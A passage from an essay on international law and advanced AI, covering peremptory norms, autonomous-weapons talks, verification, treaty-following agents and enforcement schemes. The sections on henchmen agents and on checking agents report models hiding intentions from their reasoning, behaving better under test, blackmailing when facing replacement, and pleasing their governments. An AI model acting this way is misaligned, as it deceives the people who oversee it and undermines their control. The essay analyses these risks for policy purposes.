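The text then weakened almost hour by hour. According to *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (Løvold 2026), the planned protocol first became an instrument with "binding and non-binding elements". At about two in the morning on Saturday 21 November, the draft still provided for states to negotiate an instrument with prohibitions and restrictions. Russia reportedly objected to the word "negotiate" and to the mention of prohibitions and restrictions. By half past three, "elaborate" had replaced "negotiate", and the prohibitions and restrictions were gone.

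The states therefore agreed to develop a text by consensus without deciding whether it will be binding. According to The Science Diplomat's *U.N. advances autonomous weapons rules without committing to a treaty* (2026), the experts have two years to write it. JURIST's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026) attributes the lack of a treaty mandate to American as well as Russian opposition. Supporters of a treaty could negotiate one outside the CCW, as campaigners and friendly governments did for landmines in 1997. That would free them from the veto, but the countries whose weapons worry them most would probably not join.

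The American position on wider controls is unclear. In September 2026 President Trump told the General Assembly that the United States "totally rejects" any "globalist scheme" to control AI, as Global Times' *World leaders call for stronger AI safeguards at UN General Assembly* (2026) reports. In November Trump met President Xi in Shenzhen and said afterwards that they had agreed that some "joint guardrails" were needed, but gave no details. According to the Chinese account, quoted in Thorbecke's *The AI arms race has a new front* (2026), the two countries should keep AI "always under human control". Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the leaders had agreed that humans must always be involved in military decisions made with AI, but Voice of America's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* (2026) notes that no written statement from the talks included this.

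Spoken promises can create legal duties. In 1974 the ICJ held that public statements by France's president and ministers had bound the country to stop nuclear tests in the atmosphere. Those statements were specific enough for other governments to know what France would no longer do. The word "guardrails" is not that specific, and Bessent's version leaves unclear whether a human must approve each attack or only the campaign as a whole. The Shenzhen accounts are therefore best read as a basis for negotiation.

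The UN has set up a scientific panel on AI and a Global Dialogue on AI Governance, but neither can make binding rules. In September, its human rights chief, Volker Türk, called for common safety limits and independent verification, according to Arete News' *U.N. rights chief pushes AI ‘red lines’* (2026). That month the leaders of 21 countries and the European Commission asked for mandatory testing of the most advanced AI and a possible international oversight body, as Stanciuc (2026) reports in *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call*. At a summit in Barbados on 23 November, Secretary-General António Guterres urged states to agree within a year on a framework for managing AI risks, with independent oversight, according to Xinhua's *Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks worldwide* (2026).

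The red lines campaign will almost certainly miss its deadline. By early December 2026 governments had not agreed on any list of prohibitions, and the Secretary-General's new timetable runs to late 2027. The organisers report six workshops and contact with diplomats from more than twenty countries. They say the same six concerns came up at every workshop, including loss of control, cyberattacks, and help with making biological or nuclear weapons. This is useful preparation for a treaty, but people who attend such workshops are more likely than most officials to favour red lines.

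### Two candidates under the double acceptance test

A prohibition on AI would become peremptory only if states accepted it first as general international law and then as a rule that allows no derogation.

A ban on weapons that kill without meaningful human control fails the first part of the test for a peremptory norm, because it is not yet a rule of general international law. Controls have the support of 163 states, or 84 per cent of the UN's members. But the main obstacle is that a vote for controls shows that a government wants a rule, not that it believes one already binds it. The demand for a new treaty even suggests that many governments think present law leaves gaps. Governments also disagree about what the ban should cover.

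A treaty with a clear prohibition, ratified across all regions, could change that, especially if states outside it began to treat the prohibition as law. Evidence of this would include military manuals that describe such weapons as illegal, court rulings, and protests that a user has broken the law. American and Russian opposition alone would not stop the rule from becoming peremptory.

The ban would still have to pass the second part of the test. If two allies agreed to let each other's autonomous weapons shoot intruders along a shared border, for example, other governments would have to regard that agreement as void. The landmine treaty shows that wide ratification can fall far short of this kind of acceptance. It allows no reservations, but a party may withdraw, and Finland, Poland and the three Baltic states did so in 2025 and 2026 because they feared a Russian attack.

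Human control over nuclear launch is a more promising candidate, because no government openly claims a right to hand the decision to a machine. But it also currently fails the first part of the test. The 2022 and 2024 statements describe what a few governments intend to do, not what they think the law requires, and Russia joined neither. If all nine nuclear-armed states declared that international law requires a human decision, and most other states agreed, the legal position would change quickly. A government that already keeps humans in charge would give up little by making such a declaration.

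The second part would depend on how states treat emergencies. The Soviet Union built a system called Perimeter to make retaliation possible after an attack had killed its leaders, though human officers reportedly remained part of the launch process. A government might accept human control in general and still want an exception for that case. The case for peremptory status would be stronger if there were evidence that states reject even this exception and would treat an agreement allowing it as void.

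### Acts already banned and new bans on systems

International law already prohibits many dangerous uses of AI. An army that used AI to pick out and kill members of an ethnic group, intending to destroy the group, would commit genocide just as it would with rifles. The ICJ held in 1996 that humanitarian law applies to future weapons as well as past ones. *Of Code and Consequence* (Anand, 2024) examines what AI means for the ban on direct and public incitement to genocide.

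AI could make intent easier or harder to prove. Written instructions for an AI system to select targets by ethnicity might give a court the direct evidence it usually lacks. But a commander could say that the system found the pattern in the data itself and that nobody had asked it to single out the group.

*International Criminal Law and the Future of Humanity* argues that "omnicide", the intentional destruction of humanity, is distinct from genocide and crimes against humanity and needs its own convention. Genocide has to target a particular group, and a person who wants to kill everyone might not be singling one out. Any gap in the existing rules is probably smaller than the essay suggests, because mass killing of civilians can be a crime against humanity without an intent to destroy a particular group.

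A crime of omnicide would also not cover the danger behind most calls to ban superintelligence, which is that developers who intend no harm could lose control of what they build. Only a rule about building or running the system would apply before the damage was done. None of the eight norms on the International Law Commission's list forbids building or owning a technology. The closest precedents are treaties such as the Biological Weapons Convention, which bans developing, acquiring and stockpiling biological weapons.

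### Does existing law already require regulation?

An article in the *Michigan Journal of International Law* argues that states do not need a new treaty to have a duty to act. Druzin, Boute and Ramsden (2025), in *Confronting Catastrophic Risk*, derive a duty to regulate AI against the risk of human extinction from the right to life and the precautionary principle. They do not rely on peremptory norms. Their argument has four steps:

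1. Under the precautionary principle, states may not use scientific uncertainty as a reason to postpone cost-effective measures against serious or irreversible damage. The principle began in environmental law, but it now extends to public health and dangerous technologies.
2. It requires states to act and does not merely permit them to. In 2011 a chamber of the International Tribunal for the Law of the Sea treated precaution as part of a state's duty of care wherever there are "plausible indications of potential risks".
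3. The right to life obliges a state to protect people from foreseeable threats, including those that private companies create. The threat need not be imminent.
4. States must therefore assess the risk of extinction from AI and regulate its development. The article leaves the form of regulation open.

It is well established that a state's duty to protect life includes supervising companies. The European Court of Human Rights has applied this duty to dangerous activities such as running a waste site. It would be odd to exempt AI laboratories whose own managers warn of catastrophe.

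The other steps are less secure, and Druzin and colleagues cite authorities against them. A World Trade Organization panel found in 2006 that no international court had authoritatively recognised precaution as a principle of general or customary law. Some scholars think the principle applies only to the environment. James Crawford, later an ICJ judge, thought it could be read as justifying regulation without requiring it.

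One of their main examples also supports their argument less than they need. In *Daniel Billy v. Australia* (2022), the UN Human Rights Committee considered a threat to life from rising seas ten to fifteen years ahead, which supports the claim that a threat need not be imminent. But the Committee found no violation of the right to life, partly because Australia still had time to protect the islanders. It upheld the islanders' complaint on other grounds. A government could similarly argue that it still has time to protect people from AI.

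Critics of the precautionary principle object that it would sacrifice definite benefits to avoid a speculative harm. Druzin and colleagues respond by citing Cass Sunstein, an American legal scholar and well-known critic of the principle, who accepts a large margin of safety where a catastrophe is possible and nobody can calculate its probability. That is a fair answer to anyone who wants no regulation, but a government would still have to decide how much regulation is enough.

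Enforcement would also be difficult. The article's case for human rights law rests partly on the courts and committees that can hear complaints. But no human rights court has binding jurisdiction over the United States or China, and China never ratified the main treaty on civil and political rights. The right to life binds both countries as customary law, but few states have accepted a detailed customary duty to take precautions against AI.

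The right to life doesn't give the duty peremptory rank either. The Human Rights Committee suggested in 2001 that the right is at least partly peremptory. The clearest peremptory element is the ban on arbitrary killing by the state, while the duty to regulate dangerous companies leaves governments a wide choice of means. A court could try to infer peremptory rank from the risk of extinction, as the Inter-American Court did for the environment in AO-32/25, but it would likewise be skipping the evidence of what states accept.

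The article makes a reasonable case that a state with large AI developers must at least investigate the risk and supervise those developers. Its argument does not support a duty to ban superintelligence. A government with a weak licensing scheme could claim to meet the duty to investigate and supervise.

### Inspectors or an unwritten norm

Governments that want a firmer rule could write a treaty with inspectors, rely on an unwritten norm, or use both.

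| | Treaty with inspectors | Unwritten peremptory norm |
|---|---|---|
| States bound | Those that join | All, including objectors |
| Leaving | Usually possible after notice | Impossible |
| Finding a breach | Declarations, inspections and chip records | Foreign intelligence, leaks and journalism |
| Changing the rule | Members amend the text or adjust a limit | A very large and representative majority must accept a new norm of equal rank |

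A limit on training needs a treaty because nobody outside a data centre can easily tell whether its chips are training a forbidden model or answering customers' questions. The limit will also need frequent revision, because better algorithms produce more capable models from the same amount of computing. If the computing needed for a given level of ability fell by two-thirds every year, then after three years a training run of 10²⁴ FLOP would produce a model that takes 2.7 × 10²⁵ FLOP to train today. A treaty council could lower the limit in time, but the process for changing a peremptory norm is far too slow.

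A written text would also suit treaty-following AI, a proposed kind of agent that would refuse orders that breach a designated treaty.

The red lines organisers cite the chemical and biological weapons treaties as proof that rivals can cooperate, but the more instructive fact is that only the chemical treaty has inspectors. Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, inspectors oversaw the destruction of more than 72,000 tonnes of declared chemical weapons. The Soviet Union secretly expanded its biological weapons programme after joining the Biological Weapons Convention. Inspection can also fail, as it did in Iraq, which hid a nuclear weapons programme until 1991 while inspectors visited the sites it had declared.

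China proposed a dedicated international AI organisation in July 2025. A post on Völkerrechtsblog supports creating one and cites the International Atomic Energy Agency as a precedent. Such a body could inspect only where governments let it in. Scher and colleagues concede that verification might expose sensitive information and that the political will for their proposed agreement does not exist.

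An unwritten norm is more realistic for nuclear launch, because no nuclear power is likely to show foreign inspectors how its command system works. Such a norm would bind even states that refused to sign a treaty, and no single delegation could delete it during negotiations. Enforcement would depend on officers and government lawyers objecting internally, so a secret breach might go unnoticed for years.

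A treaty and a norm can also support each other, as the Genocide Convention and the peremptory ban on genocide do. A treaty on autonomous weapons could start among willing states and supply a definition, although that definition would spread only if other states accepted it.

Any such treaty would also have to respect existing peremptory norms. Scher and colleagues' proposed means of enforcement include disrupting the development of superintelligence if necessary. Sanctions or export controls would raise no special difficulty. But if the members authorised one another to bomb a data centre in a country that had not joined, the agreement could conflict with the ban on aggression. If it did, the whole treaty would be void under Article 53, including the clauses on inspections. The drafters could avoid this by leaving any use of force to the Security Council, where China, Russia or the United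 States could veto it.

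## What advanced AI would change in the conditions for compliance

Most governments comply with the core prohibitions under conditions nobody planned. Other states can usually see a conquest or a massacre. A ruler who orders one needs thousands of people to carry it out and usually gains only a limited amount. Other states can still punish the lawbreaker years later, so they have time to agree on what to do. Advanced AI could change each of these conditions, both for the existing norms and for any new prohibition on AI itself.

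The main concern is AI agents, programs that pursue a goal through many steps with little supervision. Future agents may be able to do nearly anything a person can do at a computer, and a government could run millions of copies. No state has yet handed most of its work to them, so predictions about how such a state would behave are mostly inference.

### Seeing the breach

We can only guess how advanced AI would change the visibility of violations. Conquest should stay about as visible as it is now, because an invader with better software still has to put forces on its neighbour's land. Mass killing may become easier to expose, because AI can compare satellite images and intercepted messages much faster than human analysts can. But a government could also use AI to produce so much fake footage that people stop believing real footage.

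Breaches of a prohibition on AI would be harder to see, because the forbidden act takes place inside a computer. *Treaty-Following AI* (Maas and Olasunkanmi, 2025) compares several promises a state might make. If a state broke a promise to share the benefits of its AI, the recipients would soon notice. If it broke a promise not to launch cyberattacks on a rival's infrastructure, the rival would notice the attack but might be unable to prove who launched it. Outsiders might not discover for a long time that a state had broken a promise not to automate AI research on its own networks.

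Secret programmes have also tended to need many people. The Soviet biological weapons programme employed tens of thousands, yet Western intelligence agencies underestimated its size until defectors described it. If AI agents did most of the work, a similar programme would probably have fewer buildings to photograph and fewer potential defectors.

States may never accept a prohibition that they cannot check. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025), which draws on 18 expert interviews, warns that a state may refuse to limit its own AI if it cannot trust its rivals to do the same. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) proposes that verification and enforcement should make violations many times harder, for example by making a prohibited training run take more than 100 times as long. A three-month run would then take more than 25 years. Slowing violations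 may be a better aim than perfect detection, because other states would have time to respond even if they found out late.

### Fewer accomplices

A ruler who orders an atrocity today depends on officials and soldiers, some of whom may refuse or leak. Maas and Olasunkanmi call AI agents that are loyal to their government but ignore the law "henchmen", and expect them to be more willing accomplices than people. A henchman would have no conscience to overcome, little reason to leak, and no fear of a travel ban, the International Criminal Court or a change of government. They also cite experiments in which delegating tasks to AI made people behave less honestly, and in which machines obeyed requests to cheat much more often than people did.

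The American interrogators of 2002 wanted legal cover before they waterboarded a prisoner. A henchman would not ask for a memorandum.

Human officials often escape punishment for breaking the law, because of immunity, pardons and the difficulty of suing a government. Lawfare's *Proceedings of the 2025 Workshop on Law-Following AI* (2026) explains that countries therefore try to prevent abuses in advance, through oaths, careful hiring, supervision and court orders. The more than forty scholars at the workshop disagreed about how well liability would restrain private companies that use AI agents, but few disputed that it would deter a government's AI agents less than its human officials.

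The number of accomplices could greatly affect whether a secret breach is exposed. Suppose that each person who knows about the breach has a 1 per cent chance of exposing it in any year, independently of the others. If 50 people know, the chance that it is exposed within five years is about 92 per cent. If AI agents do most of the work and only five people know, the chance is about 22 per cent. The 1 per cent is invented, but other small fixed risks per person would also produce a large drop.

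This would affect some prohibitions sooner than others. An AI agent can plan a massacre or choose its victims from a database, but people still have to do the killing, at least until autonomous weapons can replace most of an army. Surveillance, cyberattacks and forbidden AI research require far fewer people.

Copies of one agent are also much more alike than soldiers are. In a human army, a few people may refuse an order while most obey. If every copy has the same training, nearly all may obey or nearly all may refuse. A reliable tendency to refuse could therefore protect people better than the scattered objections of officers do now, but a government that removed it would face almost no resistance from its agents. This too is inference. If it is right, the agents' design would matter far more than any single official's character does today.

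Henchmen would cause trouble for honest governments too. An agent might break a treaty without being ordered to, because it judged that doing so would help its government. Other states could not easily tell whether someone had ordered the breach, and Maas and Olasunkanmi expect them to assume that someone had. A government that intended to keep its promises might therefore be unable to convince other states that it would.

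### Gains, immunity and time

In the earlier model of exclusion, a government gained 100 from a breach and lost 135 if other states permanently shut it out of trade and finance. If other states detect only half of all breaches but punish those fully, the expected loss falls to 67.5 and the breach becomes worthwhile.

Suppose instead that everyone sees the breach, but after five periods the violator's lead in AI makes it immune to punishment. It might by then replace the imports it has lost, or defend itself against anyone who threatens it. Its loss is:

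15 × (0.9 + 0.9² + 0.9³ + 0.9⁴ + 0.9⁵) ≈ 55

The table adds combinations of these changes. The gain from the breach is still 100.

| Assumption | Expected loss | Deters the breach? |
|---|---|---|
| Original case | 135 | Yes |
| Others detect half of all breaches | 67.5 | No |
| Violator becomes immune after five periods | 55 | No |
| Half detected, and immune after five periods | 28 | No |
| All detected, but exclusion starts in the third period and ends after the fifth | 30 | No |
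| AI helps others detect 95 per cent, with no immunity | 128 | Yes |

Other states need to detect more than about 74 per cent of breaches if punishment is lasting. If detection is perfect, the violator has to remain punishable for at least thirteen periods. The fifth row is probably the most worrying, because coalitions have often been slow. For example, the first binding UN sanctions on South Africa came 15 years after the General Assembly called for a boycott.

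AI could also raise the gain from breaking a rule. A state that breaks a ban on AI research may get systems that speed up its later research, so its lead could keep growing, whereas a state that conquers a province has to garrison it and can't conquer the next one much faster. If the breach were worth more than 135, even certain and permanent exclusion would not deter it.

Advanced AI could either weaken or strengthen the incentive for conquest. If wealth comes to depend more on computing than on land, most territory should become less tempting to seize. A few places could become more tempting, such as Taiwan, which makes most of the world's advanced chips, although an invasion might well destroy the factories. Nobody has good evidence on which effect would be larger.

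Even before a rival breaks a rule, weaker states have reason to worry about its growing immunity. Maas and Olasunkanmi note that a state lagging in AI may doubt a leader's promise to share the benefits, because the leader could break it once far enough ahead. The lagging state may then see little point in signing an agreement, or may try to stop the leader while it still can.

Slowing a breach helps with all of these problems. If a period is a year and a violator has to wait 25 years for a gain of 100, that gain is worth only about 7 today, so even weak sanctions might deter the breach. This estimate is optimistic, because better algorithms would shorten the wait. Governments could also prepare sanctions in advance and let AI systems impose them within hours of a breach, but this could punish an innocent state if the systems misread the evidence.

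### Agents that refuse to break a treaty

Another response is to build law-following AI, meaning agents that refuse illegal orders and also refuse to use illegal means to carry out lawful ones. Supporters prefer law to a developer's chosen moral values because legislatures and courts have more authority than developers to set limits, and because there are established ways to settle what a law means. Treaty-following AI applies the idea to states, so that an agent does what its government asks unless that would breach a treaty the government has designated.

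Maas and Olasunkanmi suggest that an AI agent could reason through the law in writing before it acts. Suppose two states have promised not to break into each other's power grids, and an official in one state asks an agent to find out how much electricity the other state's data centres use.

1. The agent looks for treaty problems in the goal and in its plan. The goal seems lawful, but the plan involves entering the grid operator's network.
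2. It finds the relevant clause and considers plausible readings of it, such as whether "break into" covers copying data without disrupting anything.
3. If the text is unclear, it consults other relevant law, or the rulings of a tribunal set up under the treaty, and ranks the readings.
4. It estimates how likely the plan is to be a breach and compares this with the legal risk that the treaty allows.
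5. If the risk is too high, it refuses and looks for another way, such as estimating the figure from satellite images.

With agents like these, a government could promise that they would refuse to attack hospitals' computers or support a coup abroad, even if a later minister ordered them to. A leading state could also use them to make its promise to share the benefits of AI much harder to break. Inspectors might need to see fewer secrets, because they could check how the agents were built without reading every order a ministry gave them.

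Such a treaty could be far longer than a normal one. AI agents can search a huge text quickly, so negotiators could write rules for particular military bases or undersea cables and deal with likely loopholes in advance. But someone would still have to negotiate all those rules, and longer texts can contain more contradictions.

The treaty would also have to settle who is responsible when an agent breaks it. The International Law Commission's commentary on its 2001 articles requires an act of a state to involve "some action or omission by a human being or group". If an agent attacked a power grid without orders, a government might argue that no human had acted. Maas and Olasunkanmi reply that people chose to deploy and instruct the agent, and that the state supplies the agent's computing power and can switch it off. They would prefer states to remove the doubt by accepting responsibility for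 their agents in the treaty. That seems wise, because agents may otherwise look for the same loophole.

### Checking the agents

The other parties would need to know that a government's agents were, and remained, treaty-following. Maas and Olasunkanmi list several possible checks. Inspectors could compare a running model with an approved copy to make sure nobody had altered it. They could look for unexplained energy use in a data centre, which might mean that agents were doing more calculation than their written reasoning showed. Agents could also connect regularly to a certified server, where a third party's AI would check a random sample of their legal judgements.

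These checks work only on the agents that inspectors know about. A government could run approved agents in its ministries and AI henchmen in a hidden data centre, or use a private company as cover. Treaty-following AI therefore makes it less important to monitor what officials order, but more important to find all the large computers that could run agents. Each new generation of models would also need approval.

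An approved agent might still fail to follow the treaty. Its written reasoning may not show how it reached its decision, and experiments suggest that developers who penalise a model for expressing bad intentions in its reasoning can teach it to hide them. Some models also behave better when they recognise that they are being tested. A group of agents might together break the treaty through steps that are each lawful on their own.

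The agent may also tell its government what the government wants to hear. The 2002 torture memoranda required skilled lawyers who were willing to read the word "severe" implausibly narrowly. An agent trained to please could produce a hundred such arguments in an afternoon, some too sophisticated for human reviewers to refute. A treaty could limit this risk by letting an independent tribunal decide disputed meanings, including in hypothetical cases before anyone has acted.

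Agents don't yet follow rules reliably enough for this purpose. Maas and Olasunkanmi cite tests in which leading models resorted to blackmail or leaked secrets when they faced replacement, often despite direct instructions not to. They concluded in 2025 that agents were probably still too unreliable for treaty-following AI. In May 2026, Lawfare still described making an agent reliably do what its user intends as an unsolved technical problem. *Mind The Gap* (2026) lists the reasoning loop among the legal proposals that require more than current technology can do, because it assumes that an agent can reflect on legal questions and decide to refuse. Better legal knowledge won't solve this by itself, since an agent can understand a rule and still break it.

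### Norms without an agreed text

Treaty-following AI needs an agreed text, but no treaty lists the peremptory norms. Treaties do at least define genocide and torture, and agents could follow those definitions. For "the basic rules of international humanitarian law" or the limits of self-defence, an agent would have to infer what states accept from decades of practice and statements. Maas and Olasunkanmi start with new treaties about AI and leave the rest of international law for later, reasoning that agents that cannot follow a treaty written for them will not be able to follow the rest.

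In *Large Language Models and International Law*, Deeks and Hollis (2025) tested how chatbots handle unwritten law by asking ChatGPT and Meta AI whether various rules were part of customary international law. Many answers were sensible. ChatGPT classified the ban on torture as custom, but not a general ban on the death penalty. It also explained why the countries that still execute people are too numerous to treat as persistent objectors.

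The answers became much worse when the two scholars asked for evidence. ChatGPT had told them that ten countries, including Nigeria and Indonesia, accepted a rule on when a state is responsible for armed groups it controls, but its only source for all ten was a set of guidelines on violence against gay and transgender people in Africa. ChatGPT later cited an African Union meeting whose record did not mention the subject. Meta AI invented an ICJ ruling on the death penalty.

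Deeks and Hollis then asked ChatGPT how it had reached its conclusions. It correctly described the standard method for identifying custom. But in a separate conversation it explained that it predicted likely words from patterns in its training and was not independently evaluating evidence of what states do or accept as law. Deeks and Hollis concluded that it could describe the method but was only imitating its use.

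A chatbot's account of its own workings is weak evidence, and the false citations are stronger. The version of ChatGPT tested had information only up to July 2024. Newer models can find and read documents, so they should produce fewer false citations. It will still be hard to know whether a model has weighed the evidence or settled on the familiar answer first. Critics raise the same doubt about judges, and the ICJ did not work through the whole test when it called the ban on torture peremptory.

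Governments could also manipulate what AI models say about unwritten law. Deeks and Hollis worry that a model's account of the law may depend more on how often a claim appears online than on who made it, which would encourage states to flood the internet with their preferred version. Governments or their supporters may already do this with news. Maas and Olasunkanmi describe a pro-Russian network that produced up to 10,000 articles a day, probably to influence chatbots. Later tests found that leading chatbots repeated false narratives about a third of the time. A state that wanted a wider right of self-defence could publish thousands of legal commentaries claiming that most governments already accept it.

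States could protect the norms by keeping a certified public record of their legal positions and telling agents to rely only on that record. They could also write the central cases into a short treaty, for example a ban on helping to annex territory or destroy an ethnic group. The treaty would cover less than the norms, but agents could apply it and other states could test whether they did.

An agent that treated its treaty as the highest authority might carry out a void treaty, such as an agreement to partition a neighbour. The parties would have to add a clause telling their agents that peremptory norms come first, so the agents would need some understanding of unwritten law.

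### One authority or several

Because of these difficulties, some people doubt that rival states can enforce any prohibition for long once AI is advanced enough. The philosopher Nick Bostrom calls a world a "singleton" if it has a single decision-making agency at the highest level, able to prevent threats to its own supremacy. In *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), he argues that some future technology might let small groups devastate civilisation, and that preventing this could require very effective policing within countries and strong global governance.

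A single authority would solve several problems in the model. It would not need to persuade twenty states to share the burden of punishing violators, and no rival could become too powerful for it to punish. But in *Superintelligence* (2014), Bostrom defines a singleton broadly enough to include a world dictatorship, a democratic world government, and a strong set of global norms with effective provisions for their own enforcement. Peremptory norms would come close to qualifying if states enforced them reliably. The practical disagreement is therefore about who should hold the power to enforce.

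A single authority would be dangerous if it was cruel or mistaken, and AI could make its mistakes last. In *AGI and Lock-in*, Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman (2022) argue that an institution run by artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that matches people at most mental work, could preserve its goals exactly, keep acting on them and prevent disruption. Past regimes fell because of foreign intervention, the ageing and death of their leaders, changes in technology and society, or revolt. An AI-run institution might escape all of these. Finnveden and his colleagues think it could pursue the same aims for millions of years if most of the world's economic and military powers set it up and let it defend itself.

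Finnveden and colleagues do not argue that this would be good. Forethought's *The trajectory of the future could soon get set in stone* also lists AGI-enforced institutions and a global concentration of power as developments that could have extremely lasting effects, though its author is not very confident that they will happen.

Peremptory status is much less permanent than this, because states can replace a peremptory norm if nearly all of them come to accept another, however hard that is in practice. If machines had permanently enforced the international law of 1825, there would still be no general prohibition of the slave trade. A prohibition on genocide might be worth making permanent, but governments would be tempted to make other rules permanent too, and nobody could later remove the bad ones.

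Other proposals spread enforcement among several powers. In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang expect states to threaten to sabotage any rival project that might give its owner lasting dominance. The sabotage could escalate from cyberattacks to missile strikes on data centres. They call this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, by analogy with nuclear deterrence.

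A multi-sovereign version would add an international body that kept most advanced chips at a few monitored sites. The body could cut off a member that broke the rules, and the members could act against the body if someone captured it. A minority of perhaps 30 per cent could switch off a dangerous project remotely. As a last resort, a single state could attack a site, which the planners would have put far from any city.

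Letting 30 per cent of members stop a project reverses the rule in the Security Council, where one permanent member can block action that all the others want. With twenty members, six could stop a project even if the other fourteen wanted to protect it. In the earlier model, fifteen of the twenty had to join before punishment worked. The low threshold would keep allies from shielding one another, but it would also let a bloc of six shut down a rival's harmless project, or threaten to do so to extract money. The states with the most advanced AI would have the least reason to join.

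An attack on a data centre would also be a use of force, which raises legal difficulties, and the owner might have nuclear weapons. If dangerous AI came to need much less computing, people could build it outside the monitored sites, beyond the reach of the switches.

For a small set of prohibitions, several enforcers seem safer than one, because if one were captured or mistaken, it could not impose its decisions on everyone. But this works only if no enforcer gets so far ahead that the others cannot hold it to the prohibitions. States that want shared enforcement would have to set it up while they are still roughly equal, and keep checking that they are. If they wait too long, a state or company with a commanding lead may become the single authority without anyone having chosen it.

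### Whose acceptance would count

A company could gain such a lead, but only states can make a norm peremptory. Suppose 165 states accept a prohibition on some kind of AI, and the two states whose companies could build it refuse. If the 165 are representative enough, the norm binds the other two as well, but it might still have no effect on what their companies build.

Companies cannot conclude treaties, but Maas and Olasunkanmi suggest other ways to include them. A treaty could require each state to allow only treaty-following agents on its territory, or hold the state responsible for every breach by agents operating there. Competing companies could also agree on common limits for their own agents, such as a ban on corporate sabotage. Such an agreement might take effect much faster than a treaty, but no public would have voted for it, and the companies could change it.

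AI systems may also help make law. Kolt (2026), in *Superintelligence and Law*, argues that AI agents will in practice be subject to law, use contracts and courts for their own tasks, and help to write, interpret and enforce legal rules. He thinks this will challenge theories that trace the legitimacy of law to its human origins. People and machines may eventually reshape the law together, and he hopes people will keep the ability to direct the process.

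This difficulty could arise quite soon for peremptory norms. If an AI agent drafts a legal opinion and a minister signs it unread, the opinion still counts as the state's, but it is poor evidence that any person believes the prohibition allows no exception. A rich state with many agents could also create far more records of practice than a poor one. The Commission's test should limit this advantage, since a million decisions by one government's agents are still evidence of only one state's position.

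AI agents could in theory become legal persons whose acceptance counted. Maas and Olasunkanmi advise against giving them international legal personality, because it would separate them from the governments that deploy them and blur those governments' responsibility. Legal personality would also reward whoever could make the most copies of an agent.

The developers' choices may matter more than any formal acceptance. If a few companies supply most of the world's agents and train all of them to refuse to help with genocide, the agents will refuse in every country that uses them, including those whose governments object. But the refusal will last only as long as the companies keep it, and a government with power over one of the companies could order that company to supply a version without it.
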